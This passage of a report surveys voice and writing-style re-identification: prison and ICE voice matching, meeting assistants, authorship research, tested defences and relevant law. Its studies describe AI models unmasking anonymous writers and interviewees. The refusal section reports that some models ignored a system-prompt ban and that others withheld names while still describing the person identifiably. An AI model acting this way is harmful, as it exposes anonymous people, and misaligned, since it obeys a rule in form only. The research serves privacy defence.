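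Prisons and their suppliers say they need the software mainly to catch people using someone else's PIN, the personal number that a prisoner enters before a call. This is a verification task, since the system only has to compare the voice on the line with one stored voiceprint. Jerome Greco, a defence lawyer who objects to much of the system, accepts that prisoners steal PINs and threaten one another's families for money. Securus, which supplies the software, told the Associated Press (2019) that it had prevented violence in prisons and harassment of witnesses and victims of domestic violence.

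Investigator Pro, part of the same software, can also search other calls for the voice of someone a prisoner has called, according to *Listening Beyond The Bars* (2020). New York officials said that the state did not attach names to the voiceprints of people outside prison. Leaving out names protects these people very little, because the phone system also logs the calls, and a phone number is often enough to find a name.

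Such a search is much more likely to produce false matches than a PIN check. Securus's estimates suggest that New York's archive could hold over 20 million calls. If the software wrongly accepted one stranger's call in a thousand, a search for a single outside voice would return about 20,000 wrong calls. An investigator could narrow these by date or telephone number, but would still start from a list of people whose only connection to the case is a similar voice.

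McCormack, of the New York Civil Liberties Union, calls the software racially biased and unproven, and objects that it catalogues the voices of friends, family and children who never agreed to this. Bianca Tylek, who campaigns against commercial interests in prisons, warned that prison staff could use calls with outside organisers to find the prisoner those organisers support.

These systems are still on sale. Securus' *Investigator Pro* page advertises software that identifies every prisoner on a call, regardless of whose PIN they use. In July 2026 a competitor, LEO Technologies, launched Verus Voice AI. Its product page says agencies can "upload any voice sample" and search all conversations for a match. The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* contrasts this with the company's press release, which emphasizes that qualified staff review every finding. LEO has not named a customer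 or said whether it keeps the voices of people outside prison.

If the nurse's brother were in a jail with such a system, an investigator with access to both the audio of her anonymous interview and the jail's call archive could look for her voice in his calls. This is an inference from the advertised features, and no report describes such a search.

Human review may not filter out weak matches. The Next Web reports that a sergeant at a Texas jail checked calls that Investigator Pro had flagged with ratings of 83%, 79%, 55% and 45%. He accepted that defence lawyers could challenge the evidence but sent the recordings to prosecutors anyway. If the ratings were probabilities, the 45% match was more likely to be wrong than right.

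US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants to identify the people it detains by their voices. Its proposed system would combine voice matching with video analysis and detention records, according to *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026). Detainees would not have to read out any phrases, because the software would build the voiceprints from millions of calls that ICE has already recorded. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees (SCOOP)* (Manríquez, 2026) adds that the plan covers the people who answered those calls. When a supplier asked how long ICE would keep the voiceprints, the agency answered that it had not yet specified a period. ICE's request to suppliers, which closed on 29 October 2026, was only for information, so it does not show that ICE has bought or used the system.

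### Voice as a password

In January 2017, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began asking helpline callers to repeat a set phrase, and its Voice ID service used the recording as a password on later calls. Biometric Update's *Biggest ever deletion of biometric IDs from a state-held database* reports that HMRC collected seven million voiceprints in two years, while 160,000 people opted out. About the first five million people had no clear way to refuse.

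After a complaint from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the data protection regulator ordered HMRC to delete the voiceprints it had collected without valid consent. ITPro's *The ICO compels HMRC to delete five million biometric records* (2019) says there were five million of these, and that HMRC could keep the 1.5 million it had collected lawfully since October 2018. DWF's *The ICO takes Enforcement Action against HMRC* (2019), a law firm's summary, says HMRC unlawfully collected seven million people's data. That figure appears to be the size of the whole database, since ITPro's two figures add up to 6.5 million.

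HMRC's chief executive defended Voice ID as popular, more secure and faster for callers. According to ICAS's *HMRC’s worrying GDPR breach*, the regulator's criticism was that taxpayers are in a weak position to refuse a tax office, and that HMRC had not told them that refusing would do them no harm. The regulator did not object to using voices as passwords in itself. HMRC said in 2019 that it would continue with Voice ID, but that doesn't establish whether it still uses it in 2026.

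Private companies also check callers by voice, and screening them for fraud is among the best-known commercial uses of speaker recognition. Turkey's largest mobile phone company had collected voice data from about 10 million customers by 2014. Someone who rings a bank usually wants the bank to recognise them, so the check does not unmask anyone. But each enrolment stores a voice with a legal name, and someone trying to identify the speaker in an anonymous recording needs that link. There is no evidence that HMRC uses its voiceprints for anything except checking callers.

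### Meeting assistants

Meeting software can label the speakers in a transcript in three ways. If everyone joins a video call from their own account, the program can take the name from whichever account is sending sound, without analysing any voices. If several people share a microphone, it can compare voices within that one recording, label them "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and then delete the embeddings. To recognise someone by voice at a later meeting, it has to keep a voiceprint.

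Fireflies automatically joins Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet sessions to record, transcribe and analyse them, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI meeting assistants and biometric privacy* (2026). The company advertises a "Speaker Recognition" function. A woman who attended an online meeting in November 2025 alleges that Fireflies stores voiceprints of everyone present, including people who have no account and never agreed to its terms. Epstein Becker Green's *AI meeting assistants and biometric privacy* summarises her complaint. The recording and labelling are documented, but the storage of voiceprints is so far an allegation.

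Otter, a competing service, faces a similar claim. MLex's *Otter.ai faces US biometric privacy lawsuit over Zoom voiceprint collection* (2025) reports that Illinois residents accuse Otter of capturing "speaker identification data" during Zoom meetings without telling participants. Otter also uses recordings to improve its speech recognition. Allyn (2025) reported for NPR that the company says it de-identifies the audio first, and that a separate lawsuit questions whether this makes speakers anonymous. Deleting names from a recording would leave the voice and manner of speaking, so the doubt is reasonable unless Otter also alters the sound.

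The transcripts can expose people even if no voiceprint exists. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a meeting that a Ms Waninger left early. Fireflies kept transcribing and afterwards sent her the rest of the conversation, in which a participant hoped that a replacement candidate would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The transcript helped the person with less power here, but the people still on the call presumably did not expect her to read it.

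An employer who records every meeting builds an archive in which each sentence has a name attached. If a newspaper quotes an anonymous employee who calls a project "a bridge to a car park", the employer can search the archive for that phrase and see who has used it before, without any matching software. The employer could also train a transcript matcher on the archive. No public report shows an employer using meeting transcripts in either way, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

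### Research on recognising authors

In September 2022, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched the HIATUS programme (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure). ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022) describes two aims, identifying who wrote a text and protecting authors from being identified. According to ExecutiveBiz, the six organisations leading the work are Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California.

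The programme's manager, Timothy McKinnon, told the news site Nextgov, in an interview also carried by Defense One (2022), that the programme could help track disinformation campaigns and combat human trafficking. IARPA's *HIATUS* (2024) adds a third purpose, identifying "counterintelligence risks", a phrase that could cover both foreign agents and employees who write to journalists. The programme also aims to protect writers who would be in danger if they were identified.

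IARPA treats attribution and privacy as one problem, because both depend on knowing which habits stay the same when a person changes subject or genre. With a list of an author's stable habits, a searcher knows what to look for and the author knows what to remove. The benefits are unequal, because an intelligence agency can run the attribution tool on any text it holds, while a whistleblower can use the privacy tool only if someone makes it available and the whistleblower knows about it.

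IARPA wants tools that can explain their answers to human users in many languages, so much of the published work concerns explanation. Alshomary's *Explainability for Authorship Attribution Analysis* describes work on interpreting the embeddings that authorship models compute, so that an analyst can see which features of style led to a match. Other HIATUS researchers sped up a method that compares how sentences express events, a feature they chose partly because an author would find it hard to disguise.

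These results come from documented research, and no public document shows an agency using a HIATUS tool on a real case. According to ActuIA, IARPA hands what it develops to the intelligence agencies, which deploy it themselves, so a successful tool would leave public view once an agency began using it.

### Tools that join up accounts

The account-linking tools that ICE has sought rely mostly on clues other than voice and text. ICE (2023), a document that the privacy group EPIC obtained under freedom of information law, sets out the agency's requirements for SocialNet, a ShadowDragon product. SocialNet takes a name, alias, email address or telephone number and maps the accounts and contacts it finds across many websites. ICE says its analysts need open sources to investigate known criminals and the movement of illegal goods and people.

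Private analysts also do this work for ICE. Biometric Update's *ICE's contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* describes contractors who turn social media posts into leads and use commercial "identity-resolution" tools to compile files on people for field offices. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* that a more recent contract with the social media company Hootsuite covers monitoring, visual recognition and analysis of old posts. The published description of that contract does not mention the ability to detect that two accounts belong to the same person.

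In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, announced that it planned to buy a larger system from the company Pen-Link without competitive bidding. The system would put live wiretaps, call records, email, financial records and social media data on one platform and let agents question an AI assistant about them in plain English. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) reports that the agency skipped bidding on the grounds that only Pen-Link could reasonably do the work. Critics worry about the scale, and Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026) notes that ICE's 2025 budget was $28.7 billion, nearly triple the previous year's.

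None of these descriptions mentions comparing writing styles. An agent who has a suspect's email address rarely needs stylometry, because the address may already lead to the accounts. A careful pseudonymous poster who reuses no address or username across accounts is therefore harder for this kind of tool to find. But an assistant that can read both email and social media would have the material for a search like the one Lermen and colleagues ran, in which a language model links accounts through the facts people mention. Any claim that the Pen-Link system could do this reliably, or that agents would ask it to, is an inference.

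### Speakers recognised from transcripts alone

None of the contracts, leaked memos, product pages or news reports described above shows anyone routinely identifying speakers from the words in a transcript alone. Organisations that have both recordings and transcripts use them for different purposes. Verus transcribes prison calls so that AI can look for coded language, relationships and threats, but it identifies speakers by voice, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*. Scripps News reports that Securus has trained a language model on years of prisoners' calls to detect signs of planned crimes. The NSA's memos describe searching transcripts for keywords.

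This division makes sense because matching voices was far more accurate than matching transcripts in laboratory tests. A prison that owns the recording gains little from also matching the transcript. Transcript matching is more useful to someone who has only the words, such as an employer reading the published interview with the nurse.

The lack of evidence gives her little reassurance. The Intercept's report on the NSA's voice matching appeared about 15 years after the agency had begun using it, and only because of a leak. An agency that wants to match voices usually has to buy a specialised product, which may appear in a contract. Someone who wants to compare a transcript with those of a colleague's meetings can paste them into a general-purpose chatbot, and the only purchase on record would be the subscription the office uses to write emails.

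## Tests of defences against matching

The nurse can't stop a former colleague from pasting her published interview into a chatbot, but the researcher who interviewed her can change the transcript before anyone else sees it. Writers can alter their style, and companies that run chatbots and forums can make searching harder.

Testing a defence is harder than testing an attack, because one successful match proves that an attack can work, while a failed match may only mean that the attacker was weak. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), a contest in recognising disguised voices, therefore rates a disguise by the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it, so the rating can only go down as attackers improve.

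### Rewriting one's own text

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, found that untrained volunteers who disguised their style by hand could lower the accuracy of the authorship programs of the time to the level of guessing. Those programs measured style, but a language model can also use what the writer says.

Writers can now have a language model do the rewriting. Desai and colleagues prompted Gemini 4 Argon to make the style of texts from their experiments harder to recognise while keeping the meaning. They made two rewrites of each text, prompted Opus 5.5 and Argon to identify the author, and averaged the results.

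| Texts | Model naming the author | Right before rewriting | Right after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by the six volunteers | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting helped most with the volunteers' reviews. It hardly helped with papers, probably because it left their methods and arguments in place.

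The researchers didn't repeat this test with Fable 5.2, which had identified the users behind 31% of the original Reddit comments. If rewriting reduced Fable's accuracy in the same proportion as Opus's, Fable would still identify about 19% of users, more than Opus identified from the original comments.

Rewriting did little to protect well-known writers. Opus identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by people it rated very familiar, and still identified an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten. Reviewers were much harder to identify when their journal reviews seemed to have been AI-written from the start, perhaps because AI had supplied some of the points as well as the wording. A whistleblower can't get that protection, because the facts have to be their own.

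How the writer words the request also matters. An ordinary paraphrase may keep the author's style, according to *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026). Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, compared several kinds of rewriting. They trained one program to recognise ten bloggers and another to recognise nine prolific Google reviewers, then ran both on rewritten texts. In their own method, a small language model reads five samples of a person's writing and describes the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites new texts to remove those habits. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

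| Version of the text | Ten bloggers | Nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 77 |
| Paraphrase, with no mention of style | 37 | 29 |
| Rewrite in a neutral style | 24 | 23 |
| Rewrite based on a description of the person's style | 26 | 21 |
| The same method with a different small model | 49 | 48 |

The description of the person's style added little protection, since asking for a neutral style worked about as well. The choice of model mattered much more. The model in the last row also preserved the texts' meaning better, so some of the protection in the other rows may come from lost content. In one example, an article about "human stupidity" became one about "human behavior patterns".

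These scores come from programs trained only on original texts. When Khan and colleagues retrained the reviewers' program on rewritten reviews, its score rose from 21 to 35, which is less than half its score on the originals but about three times what guessing among nine people would give. The engineer's former employer could likewise have a chatbot rewrite her old emails and compare the rewritten versions with the review.

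A commercial chatbot would also be a risk, because the company that runs it would receive her original draft. A model on her own computer avoids that, though small models may protect her less reliably.

Rewriting can shift some of the risk onto other people. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites each student's forum posts to be closer to the average style of a group of similar writers. The method lowered the risk of attribution against three matching programs on three sets of posts, although most other rewriting methods protected students about as well on two of the sets. But Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found that authors close to the average already attract the most false matches. If many people rewrite their posts towards the same average, a searcher may attribute those posts to someone who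 naturally writes that way.

### Disguising a recording

Someone who publishes a recording can replace the speaker's voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* describes a 2024 contest in which teams built software to hide who was speaking while keeping the words and the emotion. The organisers used short passages from audiobooks to test how well the software hid the speaker. In these tests, the attacker trained a voice matcher on speech that the same software had disguised.

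Teams designed 36 systems for the contest. The attacker's equal error rate was at least 10% against 28 of them but reached 40% against only six, two of which broke the rules. Stronger attackers later moved systems from the 40% category to the 20% category. With a shortlist of five that includes the real speaker and an equal error rate of 40%, only about 27% of the people the matcher accepts would be the real speaker, which is little better than a random pick. At an equal error rate of 20%, half of them would be.

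*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes a tougher test for the next contest. The attacker is trained first on about 9,000 hours of speech converted by software from one voice to another, then on speech disguised by the system being tested. The 2024 ratings don't show how well a disguise would work against this attacker. The contest also adds a track in French, Spanish, English and German. The organisers planned to present the results at a workshop in Sydney alongside the Interspeech 2026 conference.

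Both contests require the software to preserve the words, and both treat each short clip separately. A published interview may contain hundreds of utterances by one person, which gives a program that compares word choice much more text to analyse. Aggazzotti and colleagues therefore changed the words as well as the voice.

Their software has a language model rewrite the transcript before an artificial voice reads it aloud. The best versions rewrite many utterances at once, such as 16, and also show the model the eight before them, since a reply like "yeah, that one" is unclear without the question before it. The researchers told the model to condense the text, change the length of the utterances and replace personal details with invented ones.

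Researchers disguised one call in each of 1,944 pairs of Fisher telephone calls from the same-topic test. A program that compared words could still match speakers when only the voice had changed. When the researchers also rewrote the words, the program performed at around chance, with an equal error rate above 50%, and extra utterances helped it much less. Rewriting one utterance at a time protected speakers less well than rewriting longer stretches.

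The rewriting also changed what people had said. Scores for similarity of meaning ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. Identical transcripts score 1, and models too small to follow the instructions scored about 0.5. GPT-5 preserved the most meaning, but it cut the average utterance from 9.4 tokens to 5.6. The researchers warn that sarcasm and particular turns of phrase may disappear. The nurse's remark that "the rota was a joke" could become a mild complaint about scheduling, which would not show a researcher how angry the staff were.

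A small Gemma model that can run on a publisher's own computer protected speakers almost as well as GPT-5, so the publisher needn't send a confidential interview to an AI company. However, software that detects synthetic speech could recognise the disguised recordings from a few utterances. A journalist who broadcasts a disguised recording should tell the audience that the voice is artificial, because somebody will probably notice.

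Aggazzotti and colleagues acknowledge that a program trained on disguised speech might do better at matching speakers. They tested only this kind of matching, so the results don't show whether an agent could find someone from facts that the rewriting left in.

### Editing transcripts before publication

Organisations that release text often use software to mask names of people, places and organisations. *AgentDoxx* tested this and several alternatives on 143 of its 822 synthetic interviews. It used only interviews that at least one of 12 model configurations had already identified, including some that only one had identified and some that nearly all had. Accuracy before any defence is applied is therefore much higher than on the full set.

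| What the publisher does | Share of characters changed | Average accuracy of the 12 attackers | Accuracy of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masks names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masks names, then paraphrases | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrases passages that a trained model flags | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Deletes passages that a trained model flags | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
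| Replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

After the researchers masked the names, at least one attacking model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3 alone identified the same share, so the other models identified no one whom it missed.

Masking names does so little because most of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as a job title next to a project and a number of years. The nurse's extract contains no names of people, towns or hospitals, so name-masking software would leave it almost unchanged.

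A language model replaced each true fact about the interviewee with a plausible false one of the same kind. This prevented every attacker from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, some attacking models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their original candidate. An archive can hardly publish interviews with false details, such as a dialysis nurse working in a maternity ward, because later readers would rely on them. People writing about themselves can change such details more freely, although the false details may happen to match someone else.

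To flag passages, the researchers had a language model study the attackers' searches and mark the passages that had helped them. They then trained a small open model to mark similar passages in new interviews. It found about half of the text that the larger model had marked, and deleting what it found worked about as well as adding false details. But training and testing used the same attackers, so the method may work less well against a model that searches differently.

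Li and colleagues measured how much useful information survives this kind of editing. They used the 53 real interviews from Anthropic's dataset that they counted as re-identified. Their program, AURA, uses a web-searching model to work out which details could identify the interviewee. It masks those details, writes several sets of vaguer replacements, and picks the set that reveals least about the person. If two sets tie, it picks the one that keeps more of the content.

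Three attackers with web search then tried to identify the interviewees. To measure how useful the edited text remained, the researchers listed 4,758 pairs, each combining a fact about an interviewee with something that person had said. A language model then checked how much of this could still be recovered from the edited text.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
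|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, same eight kinds of detail for everyone | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, details chosen for each person | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
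| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When the model anonymising the text was given detailed instructions about what to change and what to preserve, attackers identified roughly twice as many people as when it was given a short request to anonymise. The details that make an interview useful often also identify the speaker, so a model that carefully keeps the useful details keeps identifying ones too.

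The eight standard kinds of detail, which include age, occupation and place of birth, leave out much of what can identify a person. For the nurse, the timing of the ward's closure matters more than her age. Letting AURA choose the details for each person at least halved the number of identifications by every attacker, and almost no information was lost.

The random method uses differential privacy, which adds noise to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. At the strictest setting, the noise made the interviews useless. At the loosest setting, the edited interviews kept 59% of the information, and the attackers still identified between 4 and 10 people. AURA kept more information than the random method did at this setting and protected more people against all three attackers.

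Six identifications out of 53 is a rate of 11%, but with so few interviews the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 23%. The attacking models were also weaker than the best models of late 2026. Li and colleagues advise publishers to test a release against several attackers and to tell participants about the remaining risk. If a stronger model appears later, an archive can withdraw a transcript, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

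An archive could run AURA's rewriting on its own computers, since versions using open models did about as well. But the first step needs web search, so a search company would probably receive details from the confidential interview. People also have to check the rewrites. In a study of 122 passages and their rewrites, readers judged 87% of the rewrites faithful, which suggests about one in eight noticeably changed the meaning.

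### Refusals and monitoring by model providers

A company that runs a model can train it to refuse to name anonymous people. It can also forbid this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. *AgentDoxx* tested a system prompt that told the models not to re-identify anyone, repeating the attacks on the 143 unedited interviews. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than with any of the edits to the text.

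Models differed greatly in how well they followed the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody. Gemini 3.7 Flash still named about half of the interviewees, and Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than it had without the rule.

A model may withhold a name that it has already found. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the name had appeared in the model's search results. In 58%, the model still described the person. One answer gave the interviewee's field, two institutions and an unusual type of post, which would be enough for the user to look up the name. A provider that checked only whether the final answer contained a name would count such answers as successes.

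Without such a rule, refusals are rare, at under 2% of the texts in Desai and colleagues' experiments. Fable 5.2 declined to name anyone in 162 replies, and only 50 of them mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. Most of the others cited a lack of evidence, so the model might well have named someone if the writer had been easier to recognise.

Refusal rates also depend on the product. Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but for only 14 through the API. Desai and colleagues conclude that developers could already make their models refuse more often. They told Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before publishing.

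Lermen and colleagues suggest that refusals might help, but they doubt that providers can detect and block this kind of search. Summarising someone's posts or ranking a list of profiles looks like ordinary work. None of the three attackers Li and colleagues tested refused, although the task was to identify a real interviewee. Providers also cannot monitor open models that people run on their own hardware.

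These objections are weaker for the simplest attack. An employer who pastes in a review and asks who wrote it has made the purpose clear, so the model can recognise the request and refuse it. Recognising an author from a single text also depends heavily on closed models for now. The one open model that Desai and colleagues tested named the user behind 5% of the Reddit comments, compared with Fable's 31%, although stronger open models exist. If the few companies with the best models refused such requests, most employers could no longer do this with a chatbot.

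Refusals would protect interviewees less, because open models were among the best at finding people through web search.

Refusing also denies help to people with legitimate reasons to ask. A novelist checking whether a pen name is safe asks the same question as the employer, and so does someone trying to find out who sent them a threat. The model usually can't verify what users say about themselves. A provider could let people ask about their own writing, but anyone could claim a text as theirs.

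Lermen and colleagues also propose that providers monitor how customers use their models, but they did not test how well this would work. Monitoring could reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as one customer asking about hundreds of anonymous reviewers in a week. It would probably miss an employer who asks once. It also requires the provider to examine customers' conversations, including some from people who need privacy themselves.

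### Limits on access to posts

Forums and social networks can make it harder to collect the text a searcher needs. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outside programs can retrieve users' data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. They did not test these measures either, but how the measures would work follows from what each attack needs.

Matching one LinkedIn profile against 89,000 Hacker News accounts requires a copy of the posts from all those accounts. If a forum with ten million posts allowed one request per second and returned one post each time, copying it would take almost four months. A limit like that would deter someone who wants to unmask many users cheaply, but it would also obstruct researchers and archivists, who often need the same bulk access.

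The limits would not affect copies that people have already made, or what a model learned from the posts during training. They also would not stop an agent that reads only a few public pages about one person. A forum could show posts only to its members, but Lermen and colleagues point out that the posts are what make these communities valuable.

Speed limits also do little to protect someone a searcher already suspects. If the engineer's former employer wants to read 500 posts from an account that might be hers, the same limit of one post per second would delay it by about eight minutes.

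## Legal limits on matching voices and writing

Forums and chatbot companies can mostly choose whether to adopt the defences that researchers have tested. Laws can require them to do more, but lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules with fingerprints, faces or court orders in mind. Companies therefore have strict duties in some places if they store the nurse's voiceprint, but often far fewer if they analyse her choice of words.

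### Voices, writing and biometric data

The best-known American law on voiceprints is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). Before a private company collects someone's voiceprint, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a signed release. The company can't sell the voiceprint, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue without going through a regulator and recover at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one such payment, however many times a company collected the same voiceprint in the same way.

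The act excludes "writing samples" and any information derived from them. A company in Illinois would need the nurse's written consent to turn her interview into a voiceprint, but almost certainly not to transcribe it and count how often she says "like I say". The legislators may have been thinking of handwriting, since they also excluded signatures. But the act's list of biometric identifiers includes nothing like a habit of word choice, so the count probably wouldn't require consent even without the exclusion.

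Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act leaves large gaps even for voices. An employer can make signing a release for the collection of voiceprints a condition of employment. The act also doesn't bind state and local agencies or contractors working for them, so a company that matches voices for an Illinois prison would not need the prisoners' consent under it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more broadly, as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that make it possible to identify that person uniquely. The GDPR forbids anyone to process such data in order to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. HMRC's Voice ID service broke this rule. An ordinary recording is not biometric data under this definition until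 somebody runs it through matching software.

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition but drops the requirement that the data allow unique identification. In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission counts voice, gait and keystrokes as behavioural biometrics. When discussing software that infers emotions, the Commission says that analysing how someone types involves biometric data but analysing a written text does not. By that reasoning, the engineer's choice of words is not biometric data, though her typing rhythm is.

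That conclusion is not certain. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority. The passage is also about emotions, not authorship. Some researchers regard style as biometric, and the title of one paper on matching authors calls grammar a "behavioral biometric". But the Commission describes behavioural biometrics as movements, gestures and motor skills, which fits a handwritten signature much better than a writer's punctuation habits.

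| What someone analyses | Illinois act | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Biometric identifier | Biometric data | Biometric data |
| Rhythm of typing | Not on the list | Biometric data if it can single out the person | Biometric data |
| Choice of words, in writing or a transcript | Not on the list | Personal data if someone could identify the author, but probably not biometric | Probably not biometric data |

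### Lawsuits over voiceprints

Several people have sued under the Illinois act over software that transcribes meetings. Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter in August 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reports that they want to represent everyone whose voiceprint Otter collected in Illinois over the previous five years. Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies over an online meeting, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Lawsuit Alleges Fireflies.AI Corp. Illegally Collects Biometric Data from Virtual Meetings* (2025). An Illinois nonprofit hosted the meeting and had switched on the software. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Ethan Fricker filed a similar suit against Fireflies in March 2026.

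Other suits, against Otter and the note-taking app Granola, rely on wiretapping laws and the right against intrusion into one's private affairs. *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, a 2026 review of the cases by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, found that no court had yet ruled on the merits of any of them. The firm expected the Otter case to produce the first ruling on whether a transcription service is an outside eavesdropper or a tool of the person who turned it on. If it is a tool, the wiretapping claims become much weaker, because taking part in a conversation is not eavesdropping on it. The Illinois claims don't depend on that question.

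In *Delgado v. Meta*, the company argued that it had not used the plaintiff's voice data to identify her. Judge Susan Illston reasoned that the act "applies if it could", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. She refused to end the case before trial because Meta had accounts and matching systems that might have linked recordings to users, which left a genuine dispute to try. She also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only if the person has formally enrolled.

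If other judges agree, a meeting service that separates "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" might need consent even if it never names them, as long as it could. But the ruling only lets the claim proceed, and Meta could still win. BLB&G (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, describes other suits accusing Meta, Google and NVIDIA of using voiceprints from public audio to train AI models. The Illinois act has no general exception for recordings that are already public, so a podcaster has legal protection for her voiceprint that a blogger lacks for her writing style.

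### When anonymous text is personal data

The GDPR also covers non-biometric data, as long as the information relates to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. To decide whether someone is identifiable, courts and regulators consider all the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

The Court of Justice explained how to apply the test in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with random codes and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some commenters complained that the board hadn't told them it would share their comments.

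The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so nobody needs to analyse its content or purpose to show this. For text like the Glassdoor review, the only remaining question is whether the author is identifiable.

The court ruled that text with the names removed is not always personal data for everybody just because someone still has the key. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in a privacy law journal, calls this the "relative" approach, because the same words can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

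The board itself held the key. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the board's duty to inform people therefore applied when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back, so it is not over (*Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The review is clearly personal data for Glassdoor if the engineer gave an email address when she signed up. It is probably also personal data for her former employer, which has her emails and a shortlist of five people. It may not be personal data for a stranger who has no samples of her writing.

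The court has held that when the holder of information that is impersonal in itself passes it to someone who is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person, it can become personal data for both of them. Publishing a text makes it available to people with better tools for this than the publisher has. A researcher who publishes the nurse's interview therefore has to consider whether readers could identify the nurse. The same applies to an archive that has lost its list of interviewees.

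Cheaper matching makes it harder to call such a text anonymous. The court disregards a means of identification if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort, making the risk insignificant in practice. It might well be disproportionate for an investigator to spend days on one interview, but Li's agent spent about four minutes and less than 50 cents on each. At that price, each success would cost about $15 even if only 3.4% of searches succeeded, as in *AgentDoxx*.

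A harder question is whether an archive should assess each transcript separately or the collection as a whole. A 3.4% chance of identification is not insignificant across 1,250 interviews, since it means about 43 people. Most of the other transcripts may be anonymous in practice, but the archive can't tell beforehand which ones. If it treats them all as personal data, it needs a legal basis for publishing them and has to handle deletion requests, but if it treats none of them as personal data, those 43 people lose their protection.

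Britain's data protection regulator recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person without special skills or inside knowledge who is determined to identify someone. Web-searching agents have made such a person much more capable.

### The AI Act's rules on remote identification

The AI Act adds rules for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission gives the example of a microphone that picks up someone's voice so that software can identify the speaker. The rules don't apply to verification, such as checking a bank customer's voice against the one she enrolled.

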